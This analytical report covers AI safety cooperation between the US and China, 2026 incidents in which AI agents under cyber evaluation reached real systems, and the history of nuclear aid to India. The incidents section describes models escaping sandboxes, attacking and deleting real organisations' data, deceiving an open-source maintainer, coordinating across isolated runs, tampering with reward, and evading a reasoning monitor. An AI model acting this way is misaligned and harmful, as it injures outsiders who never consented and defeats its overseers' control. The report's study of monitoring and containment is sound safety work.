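| Verification | Unlikely when the work only confirms a known claim | Little, if both sides already know what the claim covers | Possible, especially from hardware and data-centre inspections | A hidden backdoor could let a state fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely, because they record existing knowledge | Minimal where both sides share that knowledge | Little, if they leave out security details | No direct access to AI systems, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
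| Infrastructure | Possible, because general tools also help capability research | Possible, though a shared system may reveal a rival's progress | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Considerable, through misused computing or tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, as developers chase a new benchmark | Possible through elicitation methods and measures of dangerous abilities | High for topics such as cyber attack, low for topics such as bias | Little from shared data sets, more from joint tests |

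Verification here means checking whether a claim about an AI system or its computing is true. If a government promised not to train models above a certain size, an inspector could try to confirm how much computing a data centre used without learning what the model can do. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limits what observers can learn. Their aircraft may carry only certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the observed country can inspect the aircraft before takeoff.

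The limit is harder to enforce inside a data centre, where an inspector may also see the security systems and the types of chip. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that some checking devices could work without knowledge of the hardware, and that open development, with rewards for finding flaws, would make backdoors easier to catch. But the methods for checking computing use are immature and need to withstand physical tampering. Verification is therefore a fairly safe subject for joint research, but governments can't yet rely on the results to enforce an agreement.

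Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting AI accidents or for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They carry less risk because the parties can write down what they already know. Two countries can agree that developers must protect model weights to a certain standard without describing their own defences, as countries have long done with encryption standards. The main danger is political, because governments and companies have used standard-setting to favour their own industries, though Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse by China the exception.

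The ranking covers only the risks of each area, not the benefits, which Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure. Verification and protocols may therefore be the easiest subjects to cooperate on without being the most valuable. For example, a protocol vague enough for both governments to sign might not change what either one does.

They also seem too optimistic in arguing that a rival is unlikely to gain an undetected advantage from shared infrastructure because the others could see its progress. That may be true of a jointly run computing cluster, but a rival can copy a software package and use it where nobody is watching.

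### Elicitation, reliability and the science of evaluation

Evaluations are a harder area, but the risks vary greatly with the kind of work. Elicitation methods are the most sensitive because they can improve a model directly. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Some developers later added the instruction to the system prompts of their reasoning models. A rival that learned a similar technique during a joint test could use it immediately.

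Researchers who study reliability test whether a score measures what it appears to measure. One common problem is contamination, where the test questions were in the model's training data. Evaluators can look for it by comparing scores on public and private questions, as Open Philanthropy requires its grantees to do. Learning how to do this would not give a rival a better model.

The science of evaluation is more theoretical and studies what a test can establish, such as whether success on short exercises predicts success on a long project. Bucknall and colleagues expect that this work is less likely to leak information about current systems or give a partner a chance to do harm. They don't rate reliability research separately, but they say that making evaluations more robust may not help a rival, as long as the capability being tested isn't sensitive.

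Elicitation and reliability overlap. If an American team gets 40% from a model and a Chinese team gets 60% from the same model on the same questions, the difference is a reliability problem. It may also mean the Chinese team has found a better prompt, in which case explaining the difference would disclose the prompt. The teams can avoid that disclosure by agreeing to use only published prompts, but they would then learn less about the model's maximum performance, which is what a safety team usually wants to know about a dangerous capability.

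Reliable tests also help developers, because a company that can measure small improvements accurately wastes less time on changes that don't work. If the partners published their methods, everyone would get this benefit, so the risk would be more of advancing the global frontier than of advancing a rival.

### A joint test of biological capability

Suppose CAISI and a Chinese laboratory plan to test whether a leading model from each country helps novices with laboratory work on a dangerous pathogen. Both governments have good reason to want the answer, since an outbreak in either country could spread to the other.

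The project would probably do little to advance general AI capabilities, though developers might treat a hard biology test as a target. It could help a rival much more. Each team would see how the other gets dangerous answers out of a model, and a graded test would let anyone trying to build a more dangerous model measure their progress.

The threat model would be sensitive even if the AI models failed every question, because it shows where novices usually fail. An American would normally need an export licence to send controlled biological information to a Chinese colleague. A team with direct access to the other's model could try to copy the model's abilities or tamper with the test system.

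The two countries could reduce these risks if each tested its own model at home and told the other only whether the model crossed an agreed threshold. Bucknall and colleagues call this coordination, where parties pursue a common goal in parallel, as opposed to collaboration, where they work together. Neither country could easily verify the other's report. Verifiable audits, which let an outsider confirm a result without seeing everything behind it, might eventually help.

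### A joint study of reliability

A safer project would use an openly available model that both countries already have. The two teams could give it the same mathematics and translation questions in English and Chinese, using the same published prompts, and find out why their scores differ. Bucknall and colleagues note that international teams are especially useful for testing models in several languages.

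Neither country would reveal anything about its own best models, and the questions would be unrelated to weapons. If the teams published everything, neither would gain much advantage over the other. The main risk would come from the shared testing software, but both sides could inspect it and run it on isolated computers.

### When to stop midway

Bucknall and colleagues help governments decide whether to begin a project, but don't specify what should end one. The following rules would fit the two examples:

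| What happens | Joint biological test | Joint reliability study |
|---|---|---|
| One team asks for elicitation methods outside the plan | Suspend the exchange until both governments settle what the team may see | Refuse the request and continue |
| A model gives a dangerous answer that adds to public knowledge | Stop sharing details, but warn the other government | Remove the questions that led to it |
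| Either side finds hidden code in shared software | Suspend all testing | Replace the software, and end the study if the act was deliberate |
| Good evidence shows that material reached a weapons programme | End the project | End it if the material goes beyond what the teams publish |
| Relations between the governments worsen | Suspend if the agreed checks can no longer take place | Continue |

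Either government should be able to suspend the biological test on reasonable suspicion. The teams would lose some weeks of work to a false alarm, but neither side could take back a dangerous method once the other had read it. To resume, the teams could account for every log and answer they had exchanged, then agree on a narrower plan.

Dangerous results need more care because they are both the riskiest to share and the ones the other country most needs to know about. As with published test results, a government can warn the other country promptly and withhold the method.

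Stopping the reliability study should require stronger evidence. Its results would be public anyway, so ending it protects little. The two countries would also lose some of the working relationships that, according to RAND's account of PALs, make later cooperation possible. However, if one team falsified its scores, the study would have no purpose and the other team should leave.

### The case against cooperation

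RAND describes three ways safety work could strengthen China. First, some methods can be used directly for any purpose. Human feedback, for example, can train a model to respect freedom or to follow the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. Second, some work can be repurposed, as when a developer uses a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Third, some research leads to unexpected improvements. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These are especially useful to developers who can't get enough advanced chips, such as those in China.

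RAND also applies the worry about Pakistan to AI. A government that trusts its AI more may use it in weapons or essential services sooner, including where it is still unreliable. As with PALs, the risk from this extra use could outweigh the gain in safety. It is unknown how often this would happen, but the objection matters because it applies even when the method improves safety as intended and reveals nothing to the rival about building stronger models.

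A state that shares safety research also has no good way to check a rival's promise not to put it to military use. Inspectors can count missiles or chips, but they can't tell whether an engineer who attended a workshop on testing later used a method taught there in a military laboratory. The state that shared the research may learn of a breach only when a new capability appears, and even then the rival could have developed it independently.

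One objection to secrecy is that it only delays Chinese researchers, who will discover most of the same things anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true but argues that a lead of a few months could be valuable, particularly if AI progress becomes much faster. This argument is strong for a new elicitation method but weak for a way of detecting contaminated test questions, where a few months' lead gives hardly any advantage.

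A second reply is that much of the exchange already happens outside government. Researchers in the United States and China collaborate more than researchers in any other two countries, and by 2017 China had overtaken Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, and academic papers rarely contain the unpublished methods that governments worry about. This reply therefore supports cooperation on open science but not on secret tests.

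The best response to the difficulty of checking how a rival uses shared research is to share only what would be acceptable in the worst case. Before a meeting, officials could assume that the rival's military will read everything and ask themselves whether they would still share it. This standard would allow a reliability study on harmless questions but rule out a joint biological test with shared prompts, unless the officials thought the rival already had equally good methods.

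RAND prefers discussions of nontechnical matters such as risk management, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. It points out that the United States could learn from these too, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. This fits Bucknall and colleagues' conclusion about protocols, but RAND is more cautious about technical work of any kind.

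### Areas of mutual interest

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which came out of that meeting, defines "areas of mutual interest" as research and information that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety.

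Song and colleagues cite Bucknall and colleagues, and name certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as possible subjects for cooperation. Finding a mutual interest is different from checking for risks, however. A developer might gain from sharing a safety test because it makes customers trust the whole industry, while its government objects because the test reveals something about cyber weapons. A state should therefore treat mutual interest as a reason to consider a project, and check the four risks before starting.

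The aircraft comparison also has limits. A crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, so both manufacturers lose. Song and colleagues claim that no country benefits from AI incidents, but this is too strong for military rivals. A government might welcome the failure of an enemy's targeting system if the damage stayed within the enemy's forces. The claim is much more convincing for a pandemic or an AI agent that spreads across the internet.

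Their first example of mutual interest is a carefully defined risk threshold, at which a developer must take some specified action. Developers often define thresholds by test scores, so sharing a threshold requires comparable tests, even though the threshold itself contains little technical detail. If two countries agree to act when a model scores 60%, but one country's method gives results 10 points lower, a model that scores 65% in one country would score 55% in the other and trigger action only in the first. Research on test reliability is therefore a practical part of any agreement on thresholds.

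### What joint testing has produced

National AI institutes have tested models together, but mainly with those of allied countries. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and published a technical report in December 2024. The international network of institutes ran a pilot using two tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Its members have since published the guidance on automated evaluation described earlier.

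The institutes have shown that governments can test an unreleased model together, use common software and agree on methods, but not that rivals can do the same. Britain and the United States already share intelligence, and China doesn't belong to the network. Even an ally can lose access because of another government's decision, as UK AISI did when the US export order cut it off from Anthropic's models in June 2026.

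### The US–China AI dialogue

American and Chinese officials had discussed AI before 2026, including at a dedicated meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The current dialogue began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng as the leaders of the two sides.

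On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping met President Trump in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the next exchange was due by November.

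The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. It could be useful if an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, since the victim might mistake an accident for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this possibility after OpenAI's agents got into outside websites, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The article also quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking whether the text defines an "incident" and who would answer at each end. Without a definition, each government could decide that an embarrassing accident didn't count.

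Chinese negotiators seem to have recognised the problem. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, suggests that the November talks should first define a major risk and a serious loss of control. The two governments would then agree which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what happens if one of them fails to report. These are protocols, so they carry few of the four risks. The commentary also calls for more countries to take part, and Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants a central role for the United Nations.

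When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or how they would apply. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. While offering China this kind of help, the United States withdrew another when the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

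Exchanges about testing could go further than any of this. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to share best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier named the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as a possible topic. "Best practices" could mean how to write new test questions and keep accurate logs, which the two sides could discuss fairly safely, but it could also mean how to get the most dangerous answers out of a model. The next round was set for 27 November, UDN reports, and the officials preparing it would need to decide which of these topics to allow before the technical experts met.

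## Cyber evaluations suspended after models reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each found that models in their hacking tests had attacked real people or organisations. Governments that share tests and companies that commission them usually assume that the tests will affect nothing outside the laboratory. The three testers then suspended some of their work, which left developers and governments without some of the testing they rely on.

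### Why a realistic hacking test is risky

To test whether a model can break into computers, evaluators run it as an agent with a command line and the kinds of tools human hackers use. UK AISI gave its agents internet access partly so they could download these tools. Tools that work on a practice machine usually also work on other people's computers.

The agent also needs a target. Testers often build a cyber range, a simulated network of several computers, because real attackers have to move from one machine to the next. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute also allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. Outsiders are then safe only as long as the model stays within the range.

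Testers switch off the developer's safeguard classifiers as well, because a blocked request shows only that the classifier works. But a classifier that stops a criminal from using a model to attack a bank would also stop the model from attacking the bank on its own. Anthropic later found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) makes a similar claim about OpenAI's production safeguards and the attack on Hugging Face. Both companies were testing their own products afterward, but the claims are plausible because these safeguards exist to stop hacking.

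Repeating a test raises the chance that at least one run goes wrong. If, hypothetically, one run in 1,000 fails, the chance of at least one failure in 3,000 runs is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that evaluators run cyber tests many thousands of times, and that the tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles. An agent with an impossible task is especially likely to look for a solution outside the exercise.

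### The incidents

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, during an OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

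OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber evaluations. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's and deleted some of its records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real.

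In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The January attack had gone unnoticed for about seven months, so a developer's failure to report an incident is weak evidence that none occurred.

UK AISI ran one exercise 122 times, using seven models and two ranges:

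| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that several cases came close. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs. That rate may not hold elsewhere, because some agents followed instructions that an earlier one had left online, and some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution.

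CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* reported that a private cybersecurity tester had also disclosed models exploiting parts of the open internet. Tests run with the contractor Irregular involved models from Meta and Google. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says Meta reported similar behaviour in its internal testing.

### What the three organisations stopped

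UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour of the alert the institute had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. But the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The institute had general security monitoring but none designed for the evaluation itself.

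The companies suspended more work, for longer:

| Work suspended | How long | What changed before it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Several weeks, ending by 31 August | New practices for testing partners |
| Anthropic: its own cyber tests of unreleased models | Briefly | Live monitoring and stronger isolation |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | Live monitoring, with manual review of some environments |
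| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Repairs to its research systems and no internet access |

Anthropic's post doesn't give the date it halted outside tests, and Reuters reported the length only as "several weeks". The halt covered unreleased models. Since June, selected organisations had been using Mythos 5, the model responsible for most of UK AISI's incident. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing separate practices for partners with access to that model.

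### Anthropic's new rules for testers

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the same practices. By default, the test runs in a hardened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) whose only outside connection is to the model. The evaluator checks this connection before each evaluation. The model first tries to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The evaluator also confirms that the task has a solution, tells the model which systems it may access, and runs a monitor that can end the exercise.

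Cutting off internet access would have prevented most of the incidents. Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented its own four, and UK AISI's agents could not have contacted anybody without the access the institute gave them. But OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox that was supposed to be sealed, so testers also need live monitoring. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. A different monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept describing the real internet as a simulation.

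Anthropic had made much the same mistake as that monitor. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude had said it believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that judgment. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the configuration had been the only fault, Anthropic could have safely resumed testing after closing the connection. But the model was also reckless, so testers have to assume it will use any remaining gap.

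The best argument for pausing training along with testing is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so a model rewarded for cheating on a broken task may learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real training environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward, while Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe. The experiment supports a link between broken tasks and reckless behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't claim that broken tasks were the only cause of the incidents.

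Anthropic had already tried to fix such tasks. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It later admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

### OpenAI's pauses and restart conditions

OpenAI had paused one internal model before it connected its agents with Hugging Face. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. The company restored limited access after building new tests from those failures, improving the model's training, starting to monitor whole runs and giving users more control.

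The pauses after the Hugging Face incident were much larger. OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and let some resume. Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the accident and because of preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, but *Path to Astra* says that the company paused training after the incident to harden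 its systems. The reason matters because the two problems need different repairs. A developer can fix the test environment after an accident in a test, but a dangerously capable model needs stronger safeguards wherever it runs.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out conditions that address both problems:

- Code written by a model must run in stronger isolation, and one compromised component must not be enough to reach the internet.
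- Automated monitors must watch all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.
- Training runs for the most capable models need stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring would require about 20% as much computing as the models being monitored. It aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem, and up to an hour could pass before staff had to stop the model. That is a long time for an agent that can send thousands of requests, although OpenAI later described additional monitors that stop suspicious activity automatically.

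The isolation rules are fairly easy to check, but the condition about behaviour is vague. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August without publishing what score would have kept it on hold. Its most relevant evidence came from a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of trials and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

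A month later, UK AISI got a very different result when it tested a pre-release Astra in a full simulation, again with the cyber classifiers off. According to The Next Web, Astra completed an attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different tasks, so both results may be correct. But a developer who relied only on OpenAI's test would have thought Astra safer than Sol in this respect. Outside testing is therefore useful in deciding when to restart training, which is a good reason to resume outside testing early.

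OpenAI's conditions also failed to prevent another incident on 20 September, about three weeks after the restart, when a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. This pause was shorter than the first but covered more work, including the company's own tests.

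### What has happened since October

OpenAI used the September pause to have AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training and internal use on 1 October, this time without internet access. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses, so the search also helped people outside OpenAI.

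The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents had no route to the internet they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a modest standard for models that can find flaws in well-protected systems, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had been met. On 22 October METR and the research organisation Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

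Anthropic has given METR a broader role, signing an agreement for an independent investigation of its four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Anthropic had already resumed outside testing, so the investigation could not inform that decision, but it can show whether the new practices are adequate.

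On 1 October, UK AISI published an account of its security changes and the work that remained. On 23 October, it published an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour. It had promised finer controls on internet access, monitors that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Its evaluators must now justify internet access instead of getting it by default.

UK AISI's access to new models became less certain. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports on 25 September that neither company would give the institute access to its new models, the second such refusal by Anthropic within a month. The July incidents may not have been the reason. OpenAI's refusal either did not last or did not cover every model, because the company says UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

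### What a suspended test would have shown

Without such tests, governments can miss capabilities like those UK AISI found in that model. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a research company's protected network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

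The institute published these results on 1 December. GPT-6 Astra had been rolling out since early September, so for nearly three months defenders had an outdated idea of what it could do. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that the public version had tighter safeguards than the one UK AISI tested. Those safeguards reduce the danger from ordinary customers but help less if someone steals the model or finds a jailbreak.

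The results could understate or overstate the models' abilities. UK AISI called them "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models could do better with a larger budget or a human partner. But the simulated company had no security staff to respond to the attack, and some of its Windows protections were off. A misconfigured router also exaggerated the models' success by giving them a better starting position than the testers intended. The fault put no outsider at risk, but it shows that even a team that has just overhauled its security can misconfigure a range.

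A pause in testing does the least harm when the model's release is delayed too, because outsiders lose little by not knowing what a model can do if none of them can use it. Anthropic announced on 31 August that outside testing had resumed, and the next day 9to5Mac reported the release of Fable 5.1. Unless outside testers had finished their work on that model before the pause, they had very little time to test it. A developer that suspends outside tests should delay the release by at least as long, or say which tests it has skipped.

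The case for continuing evaluations is much stronger for models already in use. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in early August, so officials wanted more of this information just as evaluators were supplying less. CAISI, apparently renamed CAISSI, has also stopped publishing its regular assessments, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. The article attributes this to a lack of leadership and changes in oversight, not the July incidents, but the public still loses another source of independent results.

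Simulations are the obvious compromise. Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident with no real targets, and the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The results therefore don't show what they would do on a real network. A more convincing simulation would help, but testers would have to keep improving it as models get better at recognising tests.

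Evaluators can measure hacking skill without knowing whether a model recognizes the test environment as artificial. Zero Energy showed that two models could take over a protected network, whether or not they knew it was artificial. Such tests can continue in sealed ranges during a pause. Tests should stop when the model can reach outsiders and nobody is watching live.

### Who took the risk and who decided

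The people and companies most exposed to these tests had not agreed to them, including Hugging Face, the owners of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package, the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted, and the maintainer whom UK AISI's agent tried to deceive. In ordinary security testing, a system's owner gives permission before anyone attacks it. Anthropic requires proof of this permission from customers who want its least restricted cyber tools, but during its own evaluations, models attacked systems whose owners did not know about the tests.

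Outsiders usually learned about the tests afterwards, when they could check for damage but could no longer refuse to be involved. UK AISI told GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, and worked with it to notify the users AISI's agents had contacted. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected. After a wider review, OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

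The testers and developers decided how much risk to take. UK AISI chose to allow internet access, and the developers let the institute turn off their classifiers. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic and its partner never chose to expose outsiders, but they relied mainly on a single layer of protection, which failed.

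The same organisations also decided when to stop and when to resume. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay Astra. The companies disagreed about how much caution was necessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in mid-August that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training.

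It makes sense to let evaluators stop their own runs in an emergency. UK AISI ended its runs within an hour, which it could not have done if it had needed outside permission. Restarting is less urgent, and the developer has a commercial reason to do it soon, so an independent tester could check the sandbox, the monitoring and the repairs before the next run. METR and Redwood had not yet done this for OpenAI's fixes. Evaluators could also get permission in advance from any outside service they expect a model to use, and block access to all others.

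## Rules for ending support in nuclear cooperation and biological research

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI had no outside rule for when to stop or restart their cyber tests. Countries that export nuclear technology have had such rules for decades, and so has the US government for the risky biological research it funds. The American nuclear rule arose from a case in which the suppliers had little more than a promise that the recipient's purpose was peaceful.

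### The reactor Canada gave India

Some of the uranium in a working reactor turns into plutonium, which can fuel a power station or a bomb. In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, as foreign aid. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), a summary of the agreement, Canada paid for the design, manufacture and supervision, and trained the staff, while India provided the site and local labour. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed, in return for a similar promise.

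The 1956 agreement gave Canada no way to check where the plutonium went. It left the fuel to be settled later, and Canada used those talks to ask for safeguards, meaning inspections and records. National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records that a Canadian diplomat, Harry Williamson, showed an American official the secret terms. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India would use them, and any plutonium they produced, only for peaceful purposes. India's atomic energy commission would keep the records and inspect itself, though Canada could ask for a joint audit covering only the plutonium from Canadian fuel. But the reactor would also burn Indian fuel, and the terms stated that nobody could tell which plutonium came from which fuel.

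The American replied that this meant Canada had no safeguards. Williamson personally agreed that the terms were bad, but said Canada had needed a deal. Without one, India would have finished the reactor alone and filled it with Indian fuel, and Canada feared for its reputation if the reactor then failed. Canada had given up most of its bargaining power when it agreed to build the reactor without settling the inspection terms.

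Both suppliers later tried to narrow the meaning of "peaceful". Schneider (1974) told a colleague in a telegram, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, that the United States had informed India in 1970 that it would not accept the use of CIRUS plutonium in explosives for any purpose. According to a 1972 record in the Digital Archive, the United States reasoned that nobody could distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapons test. In October 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would have to reassess its cooperation if India made an explosive with plutonium from Canadian reactors. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, reports that she dismissed the concern as "hypothetical".

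Touhey's *A One Way Street* describes Canadian officials who had heard British and American warnings about an Indian bomb but kept supplying India. They wanted to keep it as a customer and were sure that other countries would sell it reactors if Canada didn't. They did get better terms for later reactors. Under a 1971 agreement with Canada and India, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, was to administer safeguards at the Rajasthan power station, but the arrangement did not cover the CIRUS reactor.

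On 18 May 1974, India set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS. Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion* gives the official yield as 12 kilotons, though the true figure was probably closer to 8. India called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its agreement.

Historians and analysts still disagree about whether India broke its agreements. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) holds that India cheated, and notes that India now admits it was testing a weapon design. Rubinoff (2002), in *Canada's Re-engagement with India*, writes that India had broken no agreement with Canada. India ignored both suppliers' interpretations of the agreements, but the suppliers sent these after signing, and one party can't change an agreement by sending a letter. If India was testing a weapon design, the use was not peaceful on any reading, but in 1974 the suppliers would have had to prove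 what India intended.

### How the suppliers responded

Canada immediately suspended nuclear cooperation and most of its other aid, then negotiated for two years. According to Rubinoff, officials reached an agreement to resume nuclear assistance if the cabinet approved. Trudeau supported it, but his foreign minister, Allan MacEachen, led the opposition to a document his own department had produced. In *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation with India & Pakistan*, Martin dates the formal end of cooperation to May 1976.

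In a simpler account, reproduced on openparliament.ca, a Canadian minister later told Parliament that Canada had strengthened its safeguards, invited India to accept them, and ended cooperation when India declined. The two accounts differ on which government refused the terms. If India refused a stated condition, it knew how to restore the help. But if the cabinet turned down terms that India had accepted, India could do little, because several ministers no longer trusted it.

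Canada also ended nuclear cooperation with Pakistan, which had not exploded a nuclear device, after talks on stricter safeguards failed there too. By then, refusing inspection was enough for Canada to end its help.

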